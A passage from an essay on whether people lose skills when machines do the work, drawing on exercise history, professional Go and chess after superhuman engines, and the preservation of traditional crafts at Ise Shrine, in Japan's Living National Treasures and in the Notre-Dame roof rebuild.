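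Exercise also depends on money. In a 2021 survey of more than 44,000 Canadians, young people in the richest fifth of households reported 35.8 minutes of recreational activity a day, against 22.1 in the poorest fifth, according to *Physical activity levels among Canadians using a health equity lens*. Adults in households with the most income and education also reported more recreational activity. The pattern for total activity is less clear. *Socioeconomic Inequalities in Dietary and Physical Activity Behaviours Among Adolescents*, a systematic review, found that better-off teenagers did more organised sport, while in some countries poorer ones walked, cycled or did housework more. *Associations between physical activity levels and socioeconomic and occupational factors* notes that, among adults, lower-status groups are more active at work and higher-status groups are more active in their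 free time.

A warehouse worker who never visits a gym still gets exercise from lifting things all day. But if AI takes over most of the thinking at work, people who don't exercise their minds in their free time may get little mental exercise at all.

### What got people moving

*The Cognitive Obesity Hypothesis* lists several measures that worked: standards for walkable streets, compulsory physical education, cycling networks like Amsterdam's, and the North Karelia project in Finland. A cycle path makes exercise part of getting to work, so cyclists don't need to find separate time and willpower for it. In the United States, by contrast, the share of workers who walked to work fell from about 10% to 3% between 1960 and 2009, a loss of daily exercise that an advertising campaign could not easily offset.

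The evidence that walkable streets increase physical activity is fairly strong. A study of 14,000 adults in 12 countries linked the two, though people who like walking may choose to live in walkable areas. A later study of 2.1 million smartphone users addressed this problem by looking at what happened when people moved house. If the same person walks more after moving to a walkable area, a lifelong taste for walking can't fully explain the change. The Old Order Amish, a religious community that still does much of its farm work by hand, show how much activity can come from ordinary routine. Amish men in one study averaged about 18,000 steps a day, and about 4% of the community was obese, compared with roughly 31% of American adults at the time.

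The North Karelia project, which began in 1972, is a less straightforward example. Heart-disease risk factors fell across the population over 35 years, but the project concentrated on smoking, cholesterol and blood pressure, so its success doesn't show how to get people to exercise. It also relied partly on persuasion, combining public campaigns with changes to local food and health services.

The preprint's evidence on campaigns alone is a 2013 review by Abioye, Hajifathalian and Danaei, which it summarises as showing only limited effects on the population. That doesn't justify its blanket dismissal of exhortation, because campaigns still have some effect, and voters who have come to value exercise may be more willing to pay for a cycle path. The World Health Organization combines the two approaches. In PAHO's *Nearly 1.8 billion adults at risk of disease* (2024), Fiona Bull, who heads its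 physical activity unit, says that promoting activity must go beyond individual choices and create surroundings that make it easier and safer.

The nearest equivalent to a cycle path for thinking would be a tool or workplace that gives people some mental practice as they do their jobs. The preprint suggests chatbots that ask for an attempt before they help, or that reply with questions. These are structural measures, but a user in a hurry can switch to a chatbot that answers at once, so such designs would probably need to be a shared standard, or a requirement in settings such as schools.

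### Could thinking have its own fitness movement?

John Stuart Mill compared mental powers with muscles in 1859. *The Cognitive Obesity Hypothesis* turns the comparison into a theory with three steps. First, machines replace an effort. Then people rebuild their surroundings on the assumption that nobody will make that effort, as they did when they built suburbs for drivers. Finally, people do more of whatever has become easier, so they make longer journeys and ask chatbots about things they would once have worked out themselves.

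The preprint predicts a weaker response this time, partly for economic reasons. In the twentieth century, mental work paid better than manual work, which gave people the time and money to exercise, but AI may now reduce the pay for mental skills. However, people can afford to practise a skill without being paid for it. Americans took up weight training while strength was losing its value at work. If AI made people richer or shortened their hours, they could exercise their minds for pleasure even if no employer valued the skills involved. If they lost their income to AI, this would be much harder, and the Canadian figures suggest that poorer households would stop first.

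Another reason the preprint gives is that mental skill, unlike muscle, is invisible. Petrzela similarly told TIME that the gym makes a commitment to self-improvement "very visible". But Sandow's audiences saw his muscles and still didn't take up weights. Being seen helps only when people admire what they see, and Americans took decades to admire a trained body. Being seen can also discourage people, as it may have done in the school fitness test. Mental skill is sometimes visible too, since colleagues notice who can answer a hard question in a meeting or spot a mistake in a budget without help. AI has mostly made written work a less reliable sign of ability. The preprint is therefore right about solitary thinking, but less so about anything people do live in front of others.

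The preprint's third reason is the weakest of the three. It claims that fitness could draw on an old tradition of sport, from the Greek gymnasium to the modern Olympics, so people only had to expand what already existed. This doesn't fit Petrzela's history well, because Americans around 1900 accepted organised sport but distrusted deliberate training of the body, and most of today's American fitness culture had to be built in the following century. Mental training also has more to build on than the preprint allows. It treats organised chess and debating as marginal, and sets aside schooling because pupils study for credentials. But exercise became a pastime even though Eisenhower and Kennedy promoted school fitness largely to produce capable soldiers.

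The preprint argues more convincingly that the loss could go unnoticed, because weak judgement can keep people from seeing that anything is wrong, whereas someone with weak arms can still decide to train them. This matters most if the damage is lasting, which remains unproven. The preprint also argues that there will be less time to react, because the car took about five decades to reach most American households while ChatGPT reached a comparable share of people in about two years. But this compares car ownership in one country with weekly use of a chatbot by about a tenth of the world's adults. Chatbots have spread faster than cars, but using one once a week is a much smaller change than rebuilding a city around traffic.

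### General strength and narrow skill

The preprint only briefly mentions the strongest objection to the comparison. Strength built in a gym helps with almost any physical task, from carrying shopping to climbing stairs. Exercise also improves health, even for someone whose job requires no strength, and a machine that does the lifting can't provide that benefit. Morris and colleagues found in 1953 that bus conductors, who moved about all day, had much lower mortality from coronary heart disease than drivers in the same transport system.

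A gym for the mind would need what psychologists call far transfer, in which practising one task improves performance on quite different ones. The evidence for this is weak. People who practise a memory puzzle usually get better at that puzzle and similar ones, but researchers have had little success in showing that such training improves general reasoning or everyday performance. The preprint acknowledges that mental sports may not build general ability. It instead proposes leagues that would reward general ability, though these could encourage it only if training can improve it. It also proposes local clubs, celebrated champions, and school lessons in reasoning, memory and writing without AI.

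Thinking may have a health benefit of its own. Long-term studies have found that people who stay intellectually active throughout life tend to develop dementia symptoms later. Researchers call this resilience to brain damage cognitive reserve. The preprint does not present these findings as evidence about AI, since they concern ageing brains and not healthy young people who use chatbots. The benefit is also decades away, whereas someone who starts running may feel better within weeks.

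If mental training is mostly specific, people have to practise the particular skills they want to keep. A doctor who wants to read scans without AI has to practise reading scans, and playing chess won't do. A general movement for mental fitness would therefore be less useful than its physical counterpart, and people would have to choose which skills deserve the effort. The preprint says that people should preserve only the difficulty that builds understanding. It cites research suggesting that people learn best when they get about 15% of attempts wrong, and infers that roughly 85% of the struggle could go without loss. But the error rate can't show how much effort a machine could safely take over, because successful attempts may also take a great deal of effort.

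## Chess and Go after machines became stronger than people

Chess and Go are mental skills that people have kept practising long after machines made human expertise in them unnecessary. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround more territory than the other. *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, an encyclopedia article, records that DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in March 2016. Anyone can now get a good move in either game from an engine, a program that plays better than any human.

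In Go, machines are now so much stronger than people that a fair match needs a handicap. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, played the engine KataGo in Seoul, starting each game with a lead worth about 18 points. He lost the first game and won the next two. Before the match he said that nobody can currently beat AI in an even game, according to IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. Interviewed by Lantz in *go lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse says that another engine, FineArt, wins roughly 90% of its games against professionals at the same handicap. He thinks KataGo did worse partly because the organisers had turned down some of its settings for handicap play.

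People still care how well a human can play, even when the human needs a head start. Korean television broadcast Shin Jin-seo's match live, and he earned 250 million won (about $170,000) and a car for it.

### Who still plays and watches

Chess has grown since machines became stronger than people. Chess.com, the largest chess website, announced in December 2022 that it had passed 100 million members. Many of those accounts must be idle, so the figure is a better measure of how many people have tried online chess than of how many play regularly. Few people watch the machines play each other. By one estimate, the yearly championship between chess programs never has more than a few hundred viewers at a time.

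Go is doing less well in Korea. *A new era for go* (Kim, 2016), a newspaper column from the week of the AlphaGo match, repeated a claim that 5% to 10% of Koreans played regularly, especially retirees. In Seoul Shinmun's *The Future of AI and Humans Depends on 'Coexistence'* (2026), Shin Jin-seo said Korean Go was in a slump. He said many domestic tournaments had disappeared and only four or five players were keeping Korea competitive with China.

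It isn't clear that AI caused Go's decline. Go depended on retirees in 2016, so it was likely to lose players anyway, and people have kept playing chess even though machines surpassed them at it almost twenty years earlier. Stronger machines alone don't seem to be enough to drive people away from a game.

### Did professionals get better?

The best evidence on skill comes from Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*. They analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They compared each move with the one KataGo chose in the same position, and scored the human's move as 100 minus the difference in the chance of winning, in percentage points. If KataGo's move gave a 55% chance of winning and the human's gave 52%, the human's move scored 97.

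Professional Go players' average scores stayed nearly flat for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo won its match and strong engines became available. The essayist Karlsson first misread a chart of these averages as showing that the weakest professionals had overtaken the best players of the past, but later corrected himself.

Shin and colleagues also measured novelty. For each game, they found the first move that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in their records, and subtracted that move's number from 60. A game whose first new sequence came at move 10 scored 50. Novelty had tended to fall over the decades, because every recorded game makes it harder to play something new, but it jumped after the engines arrived.

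The two changes were connected. Before strong AI, novel moves were on average about 0.6 percentage points worse than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by about 0.6 points and novel ones by about 1.1, so novel moves became almost as good as familiar ones. One plausible reason is that players could now test new ideas at home. Previously, they had to try them in a game, and if they lost, they might never learn whether the idea was to blame.

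### Learning or memorising?

Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised the engines' moves. After they removed the moves that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40% of the total, the rest had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 had improved too, even though by move 21 about 99% of games had reached a sequence of moves that nobody had played before. Players' replies just after their opponents departed from the engine's choice had improved as well.

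In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a competitive Go player who writes as tuesdaybornwhale argues that these tests misunderstand how people memorise Go. Chess players memorise whole positions, but Go players memorise short sequences for one corner or side, called *joseki*. Early in the game these areas hardly affect one another, so a board can be new as a whole while every part of it is familiar. In one of the writer's practice games, the position became new at move 7, yet as of move 36 both players had made only moves they had memorised for that part of the board.

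The same critic's more serious objection is that Shin and colleagues looked only at the first 60 moves. They did so because an earlier study by some of the same researchers had found improvement only there. A full game usually lasts about 240 moves, and the critic holds that most of the important decisions come after move 60. On this reading, players have copied better openings but play the rest of the game at the same level as before.

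That is probably closer to the truth than the study's title suggests, but the measure may also miss some progress. The critic points out that once one side is far ahead, a bad move hardly changes the chance of winning, so mistakes look small. Late improvements would be hard to see for the same reason. Morse also says that players expected to memorise the engines' patterns but learned that they could abandon any pattern partway through if the rest of the board made another move more urgent.

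These data show no sign of decline, which is the more important finding for enfeeblement. After professionals had studied for years with a machine that could evaluate any position, their openings were better, and nobody has shown that the rest of their play got worse.

### Better openings, fewer of them

*The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examined 15,023,212 moves from 69,996 professional Go games played between 2003 and 2021. It focused on standard patterns, defined as the first eight alternating moves in a corner, and compared those played before and after February 2017, when Leela became the first strong AI program that players could use themselves.

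Players quickly replaced patterns that generations had refined with new ones that left the two sides more evenly balanced, but nearly all players adopted the same new patterns.

| Measure | Before Leela | After Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the four most common patterns | 8–13% | up to 37% |
| Concentration index (1 = everyone plays the same pattern) | about 0.005 | about 0.05 |
| Share of the pattern that became the most popular | almost 0% | up to 18.7% |

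The index is the sum of the squared shares of all the patterns. It would be 0.005 if 200 patterns were equally popular and 0.05 if 20 were, so in effect variety fell by nine-tenths.

This is compatible with the rise in novelty that Shin and colleagues found. Players can depart from established sequences earlier than before and still all choose similar new moves. The studies also differ in scope, since one follows the sequence of moves on the whole board and the other looks at only a single corner.

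The best players converged the most. The ten most common patterns of 2021 made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest this is because an engine shows which move is best but not why, so it takes a strong player to work out how to follow it up. They also found that players now spend less time on these patterns and more on the later part of the game, where preparation helps little. The study has no comparison group, but the patterns had been stable for fifteen years, so another cause for the sudden change seems unlikely.

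### Lee Sedol's answer key

Lee retired in November 2019 after a 24-year career with 18 international titles (American Go E-Journal, 2019). In a February 2026 *MIT Technology Review* article by Michelle Kim about how Go has changed since his defeat, he says that he learned Go as an art and that players used to seek something greater than winning. He adds, "But if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art." Matovic's *Article - AI is rewiring how the world’s best Go players think* (2026), a thread on a computer chess forum, reproduces parts of the article, including these remarks.

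Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, a summary of the same article, reports that professionals train every day by reproducing the engine's moves and that Shin Jin-seo now matches them more than 37% of the time. Agreement of this size doesn't prove copying. In the data that Shin and colleagues used, about 40% of all professional opening moves since 1950 matched KataGo's first choice, and most of those players never saw an engine. The two percentages may cover different parts of the game.

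Better evidence comes from the second game of the July match. KataGo began one of the longest and most intricate new corner sequences, in which a single slip can ruin a player's position. Shin Jin-seo followed it for more than 50 moves without a mistake, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. Morse explains that Shin had learned the answers from KataGo beforehand. By the end of the sequence, Shin had settled a quarter of the board and left the engine less room to catch up. He later split a large white group and won the resulting fight, so memory helped him reach a position that he then had to play for himself.

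Shin Jin-seo told Seoul Shinmun that the top players have memorised most of the engine's preferred moves, and that those who succeed make the moves their own. He also said that a player who doesn't improve falls behind, because everyone is getting closer to the engine's level. He now spends time preparing with AI that he might once have spent resting. Rewards in this kind of positional competition depend on doing better than others, so one player's progress forces the rest to improve too. A professional who shared Lee's taste and refused to study with engines would lose more often.

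The change has also made Go less social. In Segye Ilbo's *Study Groups of Professional Players Wither*, an official of the Korea Baduk Association, which governs professional Go in South Korea, said players used to think the best way to learn was to play and review a game with another professional. Now they study with software, and a long-established study group, the Sosohoe, has lost the basis for its activities.

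AI also lets players get strong advice without being invited to train with a strong group. Digital Watch reports that women, long excluded from the elite male training circles, have used AI to catch up, and that several have reached the finals of major international tournaments for the first time.

Lee's complaint is partly a matter of degree. Players memorised *joseki* from teachers and books for centuries before computers, but a teacher could usually explain the idea behind a move. Nam Chi-hyung, a Go professor at Myongji University, says in Kim's article that even the best players haven't yet worked out the general principles behind the engine's moves. Lee also doesn't think the new generation plays worse. *The More You Use AI, the More New 'Human Moves' Appear* (Jang, 2026) reports that at a conference in September 2026 he called the gap between himself and Shin Jin-seo the difference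 between heaven and earth. This is consistent with his complaint, because players may become stronger while doing less of the discovery that he valued.

### How the games keep engines out

All of this depends on players not consulting an engine during the game. The International Chess Federation forbids it, bars players from carrying phones and lets officials search players. Organisers can delay broadcasts so that a helper can't send back moves in time. Online chess sites compare players' moves with an engine's and ban accounts whose play is too accurate for the player's known strength.

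Everyone who has earned a chess title has an interest in the ban on engine help, because ratings and titles would mean nothing if they measured whose engine was faster. A player's rating rises when they score better than it predicts and falls when they score worse. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the available points. To become a grandmaster, a player normally needs a rating of 2500 and several tournament results at the level of a 2600-rated player.

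Go organisers have enforced the ban on AI help less well online. In early 2018 the referee of an online European team championship disqualified a player for using AI, but the organisers reversed the decision on appeal. The evidence was statistical and poorly presented, and accusing anyone became risky. A teacher at an online Go school found that requiring players to keep a camera on stopped most cheating in important tournaments, though a determined cheat could easily have got round it.

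The same teacher estimates that about half the school's students used AI in at least one game, and that one in ten did so habitually. The school's league had no prizes and didn't affect anyone's rating. Students mostly cheated because they got stuck on a difficult move and the engine was already open on another screen. Some wanted to look competent. Many insisted they were still making their own decisions.

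This is one teacher's account and the numbers are guesses, but it matches an encounter tuesdaybornwhale describes. An old acquaintance had reached the highest rank on a Go server and credited his improvement to studying with AI, but his games showed that he was using the engine in every one. People can evidently lose track of how much of the thinking is their own, even in a pastime they chose for the thinking.

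### When players may use engines

Correspondence chess gives players days to think about each move, and its international federation lets them use engines, partly because it couldn't stop them. The great majority of games in recent world championship finals have been draws. A player who checks every move with a strong engine rarely makes a losing mistake, and without one the game seems to end in a draw. Finalists still work hard to steer the engine towards lines it may have misjudged, but this rarely changes the result.

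Kasparov hoped for better from teams of people and machines. In 1998 he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both could consult a computer. It finished 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers a month earlier. With computers protecting both men from tactical errors, Kasparov lost much of his advantage.

In 2005 an online chess tournament allowed any combination of people and engines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. They were unusually good at deciding which positions to examine and which program to trust. This advantage depended on the engines having weaknesses that a person could notice, so the human partner had less to add as the engines improved. Many writers on work had nonetheless taken the result as evidence that a person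 with a machine would always beat a machine alone. Team chess never became a major sport, and very little of it survives outside correspondence play.

So the format that kept the machine out attracted millions of players, while those that let it in have stayed small or faded.

### Suits and the unnecessary obstacle

The philosopher Bernard Suits explained why anyone would accept such a ban in *The Grasshopper: Games, Life and Utopia* (1978). He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His full definition has four parts:

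- **A goal** that someone could describe without mentioning the game. In golf it is getting a ball into a hole.
- **Permitted means** of reaching it, such as hitting the ball with a club.
- **Rules** that forbid easier means, such as carrying the ball to the hole by hand.
- **An attitude.** The player accepts those rules just because they make the activity possible.

Suits says that cheats recognise a game's goal but not its rules. A golfer who carried the ball to the hole would be cheating in this sense, and so is a chess player who asks an engine for moves. Similarly, a Go student who wins with KataGo's moves has produced a won position without having played the game.

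The definition also explains why stronger machines did so little harm. Cars can beat marathon runners, but marathons never depended on running being the fastest way to travel. Chess players likewise chose an inefficient way to trap a king, so a faster way takes nothing from them.

Lee's complaint shows the limit of this protection. The rules of Go restrict what players do at the board but not how they prepare, so competition determined their preparation. Suits's theory gives no way to judge whether players lost anything important as a result, because they are still playing Go by the same rules. Lee also cared about discovering moves, which no rule protected.

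### When someone else wants the result

A patient having a colonoscopy wants the doctor to find any growth that is there. Making the doctor's work harder for its own sake doesn't help the patient, and if it makes the doctor more likely to miss a growth, it harms someone who, unlike a chess player, never agreed to the added difficulty. If doctors are to work without AI on some days, the hospital needs a reason that serves patients, such as keeping doctors able to catch the AI's mistakes.

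Law serves a practical purpose, though it looks more like a game because a trial has two sides and rules that forbid some effective ways of winning. Those rules exist to make the outcome fair, and the client wants to win or at least to pay less. A lawyer who spent ten hours on research that a machine could do reliably in ten minutes would find it hard to justify the bill by saying that the work was meant to be difficult.

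Readers need instructions for a boiler only to be correct and clear, but they care who wrote a letter of condolence, just as it matters who wrote Leo XIV's homily. A person who keeps a diary to think more clearly is in nearly the same position as a chess player, because letting a machine write it would defeat the purpose.

Another advantage games have over work is that a ban on engines binds both players, so neither falls behind by obeying it. This solves the collective action problem facing a firm whose rivals delegate everything they can to AI. Players also want the ban, and opponents, referees and websites have a reason to check that everyone follows it. Most workplaces have no one in that role, and their customers often prefer the firm that used the machine.

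Professions can still turn training into a game. A hospital could ask doctors to read old scans without AI, then score their readings and publish a ranking, and a wrong reading would not harm any patient. However, the practice would take working hours that somebody would have to pay for, whereas most chess players pay for their own pastime.

Suits applied his idea to a world in which machines supply everything and nobody needs to work. Anyone there who chose to build a house or solve a scientific problem would be playing a game, because they would have no need to do it. He thought this life might be the ideal of human existence. But the Grasshopper, his book's main speaker, also has a vision in which people come to feel that a life of only games is hardly worth living, and persuade themselves that their work is necessary after all.

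## Traditional crafts kept alive by law, patronage and ritual

Unlike a chess player, who needs only an opponent, a carpenter who squares oak beams with an axe needs a customer, and a sawmill can supply that customer faster and for less. Some crafts of this kind have survived because a shrine, a government or a wealthy buyer kept paying for them. Very few people practise most of these crafts, so they are a good test of how much a small number of experts can preserve.

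### Rebuilding Ise every twenty years

Ise Jingu, in central Japan, is the most revered Shinto shrine. About every twenty years, carpenters build new copies of its buildings on neighbouring plots, priests move the deities into them, and the old buildings come down. According to the Encyclopedia of Shinto's *Shikinensengū*, the work takes eight years and covers more than sixty structures. Associated Press (2025) puts the number at 125, perhaps because it counts every minor shrine in the complex. Other craftsmen remake 1,576 ritual objects, including vestments, weaving tools, weapons and musical instruments, which gives many other trades a large order once in a generation.

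The encyclopedia also says a rebuilding requires 122,000 carpenters, which presumably means days of work. If so, about sixty carpenters working full time could finish the job in the eight years.

The twenty-year interval suits training, because a carpenter who joins one rebuilding at 25 can lead part of the next at 45 and advise on a third at 65. Satoru Otowa of the shrine's public relations office says in *A virtuous circle*, a sponsored article in Nikkei Asia, that a thatched roof naturally lasts twenty years. The article adds that repeating the work also passes on the traditions. Kyoto Journal profiles Kawai Takami, a carpenter who worked on the 2013 rebuilding and now spends most of his time working on other traditional buildings or teaching younger craftsmen. Few carpenters could live for twenty years on what Ise pays them, so the shrine relies on other customers to keep its workforce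 in practice.

A tradition can disappear quickly when one generation doesn't practise it. Local people sing work songs as they haul logs and white pebbles to the shrine. Japan for Sustainability's *Rebuilding Every 20 Years Renders Sanctuaries Eternal* (2013) describes a neighbourhood that lost its song after the 1953 rebuilding because nobody could remember it. The neighbourhood's leader, who had sung it that year at age eight, managed to recall the tune sixty years later, and he and his wife wrote it down.

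The same newsletter says the rebuilding has gone on "without a break" for 1,300 years, but war stopped it at the Inner Shrine from 1462 until 1585, longer than any carpenter's working life. The 2013 rebuilding was the 62nd, whereas a strict twenty-year cycle since the first in 690 would have made it about the 67th. Horikawa's *仮殿遷宮の研究* (2021), a study of provisional transfers, explains that some work continued during the gap because priests sometimes moved the deity temporarily, for instance when a rotten roof let in the damp. More importantly, everyone in Japan still built with hand tools, so the basic skills were in no danger. A gap of the same length today would be much harder to recover from.

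The shrine has also changed its source of money several times:

| Period | Who paid for the rebuilding |
|---|---|
| Before the state's tenth-century code | The chief priest, from shrine taxes |
| Under the code | The state |
| Middle Ages | Residents of every province, through a rice tax |
| Revival of 1585 | The warlords Oda Nobunaga and Toyotomi Hideyoshi |
| Tokugawa period (1603–1867) | A government magistrate, with 30,000 *koku* of rice |
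| 1869 to the Second World War | The modern state |
| Since the war | A religious corporation, with donations |

Ise City Library's *三英傑と遷宮*, an account of the warlords' part in the revival, says that the shrine's representative asked Nobunaga for 1,000 strings of coins in 1582. Nobunaga gave 3,000, worth perhaps 300 to 450 million yen today, because he didn't want to burden ordinary people. He died that June, and Hideyoshi took over.

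No ruler has paid for the rebuilding since the war. Kokugakuin University's *Religion in Modern Asia Newsletter* reported that the 1993 rebuilding cost 32.7 billion yen and that individuals and other shrines donated the money. Some observers doubted there would be another, since good timber was scarce, craft skills were disappearing and many Japanese had little interest in Shinto. The next one went ahead in 2013 and cost even more. Warham's *The Sun Goddess Moves House* cites a newspaper estimate of more than 55 billion yen. Worldkigo (2013), a blog, says citizens donated all of the money, but this is weak evidence for how the shrine financed the work.

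In May 2025 priests held the opening ceremony for the 2033 rebuilding. In August 2026 a carpenter showed Princess Aiko how he marks cutting lines on the timber with a ruler and ink, according to Jiji Press' *Japan’s Princess Aiko Arrives in Mie Prefecture* (2026). The Iseshima Tourism & Convention Organization lists a new bridge for 2029, the raising of the ridgepole for March 2032 and the transfer of the deities for October 2033. The Associated Press puts the cost at $390 million, close to the 2013 figure in yen at 2025 exchange rates.

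The shrine plans its timber supply much further ahead. It needs about 10,000 cypresses for each rebuilding, and in 1923 it began a 200-year planting programme to eventually grow all of them itself. MLIT, Japan's land and transport ministry, reports that about a quarter of the timber used in 2013 came from these forests.

The shrine at Ise has preserved carpentry skills at great expense, though no present-day law requires it. Believers want the deity to have a new house, and carpenters learn the craft by building it. A call to preserve carpentry for its own sake would have appealed to believers much less.

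### Living National Treasures

The Japanese government also pays masters of a craft directly. A 1950 law protected cultural property such as historic buildings, and a 1954 revision extended it to skills. The government can name a person or group as a "holder" of an important craft or performing art, and the press and public call holders Living National Treasures. According to MLIT's *What Is a Holder of Important Intangible Cultural Heritage?*, the education and culture minister proposes candidates, and a council decides with the help of experts. Holders keep the title until they die.

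The budget allows for at most 116 holders at once, and there are usually fewer. According to MLIT, each receives at least 2 million yen a year (roughly $13,000) to spend on training successors, giving performances or exhibitions, and making records of the work. At the minimum rate, 116 holders would cost 232 million yen a year. Twenty years of these payments would cost less than a tenth as much as one rebuilding at Ise.

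It is unclear how well this keeps trades alive. Hiragana Times reports complaints that the money doesn't cover the cost of training a successor, and that successors are hard to train even apart from the money. The number of holders doesn't show whether trades are surviving, because the government can replace a potter who leaves no pupil with a master of another craft. A better test would be whether crafts with a holder gain more young practitioners than similar crafts without one.

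The stipend also does not create customers. A young lacquer worker may learn from a state-supported master, but then has to earn a living for forty years. Ise's method is stronger in this respect because the shrine orders finished work, though only from the trades it needs.

### Counting crafts before they disappear

UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, adopted a convention on "intangible cultural heritage" in 2003. Governments that join agree to draw up inventories of living traditions, including crafts, and to help communities pass them on. UNESCO keeps a list of traditions that urgently need protection and a much longer one that mainly gives recognition. Listing can bring attention and sometimes money, but it doesn't show how many people can still practise a craft.

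Britain joined the convention only in 2024, but a British charity, Heritage Crafts, first published a more practical list, the Red List of Endangered Crafts, in 2017. It ranks crafts by how likely they are to survive into the next generation. *The Red List* defines a heritage craft as one that relies on manual skill and an understanding of traditional materials, and that people have practised for at least two successive generations.

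The latest edition came out in May 2025. The Sulkowski blog gives its full results, and Moles's *Endangered crafts* gives those of the 2023 edition.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Crafts assessed | 259 | 285 |
| Critically endangered | 62 | 72 |
| Endangered | 84 | 93 |
| Share in either endangered group | 56% | 58% |

The 2025 edition also lists five crafts as extinct. The charity's press release, Benchpeg's *Craft skills remain under threat with 20 new additions*, gives a slightly different figure of 70 critically endangered crafts. The new entries include cut crystal glass making and quilting in a frame. The number of endangered crafts rose by 19, but Heritage Crafts assessed 26 more crafts than before, so the share at risk hardly changed.

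A craft can be revived after it has died out. The 2017 edition listed sieve and riddle making as extinct (a riddle is a coarse sieve), but NSEAD, an association for art teachers, later reported that two new makers had revived it and were starting to sell their work. Two makers are too few to make a craft viable, but they can keep the knowledge in use until others want it.

### Selling handwork to the rich

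The Arts and Crafts movement, which began in late Victorian Britain, tried to save handwork by persuading people to buy it. Its best-known figure, the designer and socialist William Morris, wanted workers to enjoy making things and ordinary households to own them. These aims were hard to combine. If a chair takes thirty hours to make, a buyer who earns the same wage as its maker must work at least thirty hours to pay for it. Few workers could afford that, and factory chairs cost far less. Morris sold largely to wealthy clients, and he reportedly complained of spending his life "ministering to the swinish luxury of the rich".

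The Guild of Handicraft, a workshop that the architect C. R. Ashbee founded in London's East End in 1888, moved to the Cotswolds in 1902 and failed within a few years. One difficulty was that the Arts and Crafts movement had made the look of handwork fashionable, and shops sold machine-made goods in a similar style for less.

Swiss watchmakers did much better by accepting that they were selling luxuries. The first quartz watches, which keep time with a battery and a vibrating crystal, went on sale in 1969. They were more accurate than mechanical watches and soon much cheaper. Switzerland's output fell from 96 million watches in 1974 to 45 million in 1983, according to Commoncog's *How Swatch Saved the Swiss Watch Industry, But Not From Quartz*. Employment dropped from 89,000 in 1970 to 33,000 in 1985. Quartz wasn't the only cause. Donzé, a historian of the industry, notes that Japanese firms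 had first gained ground by mass-producing good mechanical watches.

*Technology Reemergence* (Raffaelli, 2019) describes how mechanical watches found a new and growing market after quartz watches appeared. Theories of innovation would have predicted that quartz would replace them for good. Mechanical watchmakers stopped competing on accuracy and sold craftsmanship, tradition and status. *The Renaissance of the Swiss Watch Industry* calls the recovery "as much about selling art as science". Switzerland now makes a tiny share of the world's watches but leads in value.

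The industry's comeback depended on more than love of craft. Quartz technology had nearly ruined the industry, but it also helped it recover through the Swatch, a cheap plastic quartz watch launched in 1983. Donzé attributes much of the wider comeback to the strategy of the Swatch Group, which also owned expensive brands.

Sellers of goods labeled "human-made" hope that buyers will pay extra for human work in the same way. Some probably will, but luxury demand keeps a skill alive only in the people who are paid to practice it. People don't learn to make or repair mechanical watches by owning them. Such watches also appeal partly because most people can't afford them, so luxury demand is a poor model for spreading a skill widely.

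### A new roof for Notre-Dame

When fire destroyed much of the roof of Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris in April 2019, some carpenters still had the skills to rebuild its medieval oak frame, though many people doubted it. Geographical gives much of the credit for this to François Calame, who founded Charpentiers sans Frontières (Carpenters without Borders). Hewing freshly cut "green" wood by hand had almost died out in France when his association began to promote it in 1992, according to The Art Newspaper (2024). Its workshops drew volunteers from around the world. Two of its members, Rémy and Loïc Desmonts, ran a family firm in Normandy that won the contract for the frame jointly with a large carpentry company, Ateliers Perrault.

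The nave and choir alone needed about 1,400 oaks. One of the carpenters, Peter Henrikson from Minnesota, had heard about the job through the association (NPR, 2023). The new frame was complete by March 2024.

Economists would say that the association preserved option value, the benefit of being able to do something later even if the need never comes. For 27 years, its members kept up a skill that almost no builder needed. They did it because they liked the work, and a government weighing costs and benefits in 1992 would have struggled to justify paying them. The restoration may now have enlarged this reserve of skill. In *Societal Impact of the Notre-Dame 2025 Scientific Project* (2025), CNRS, France's national research organisation, expects training centres and experimental medieval building sites to use the project's findings.

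However, Paris would still have had a cathedral if the carpenters had failed. After the First World War, builders gave Reims Cathedral a reinforced concrete roof frame, and it has served well. France needed hand-hewing only because it had decided to rebuild the old frame as it was. The carpenters also had nearly five years and only one roof to build, so they had time to recruit people and let them practise.

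### Is a small reserve enough?

These cases could support the view that remedying enfeeblement requires no change in the wider culture. A country could list the skills it must not lose, pay a few hundred people to maintain each one, and let everyone else use machines. Modern societies already rely on this kind of specialisation. Hardly anyone can set a broken leg or repair a power station, and people live longer and better because they leave such work to specialists. A reserve of skilled people is also cheap, and it avoids the collective action problem that weakens Russell's proposal.

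This view is right for many skills, especially those where a few people can do the work for everybody, there is time to train more, and outsiders can tell whether the result is good. Hand-hewing meets all three conditions, but reading medical scans may not. If the AI in every hospital failed at once, a few hundred doctors who could still work without it would be overwhelmed, and they couldn't train the rest in time. Aviation regulators expect every airline pilot to be able to fly by hand because passengers can't wait for an expert to arrive.

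Self-government is a harder case because its work falls to everyone. Voters have to judge whether leaders are serving them well, and jurors have to weigh evidence. If only a few hundred people could tell good advice from bad, everyone else would have to trust them without being able to check, which would give those few a great deal of power. Frederick Douglass's argument about education applies here too, because a citizen doesn't become freer when someone else learns to reason.

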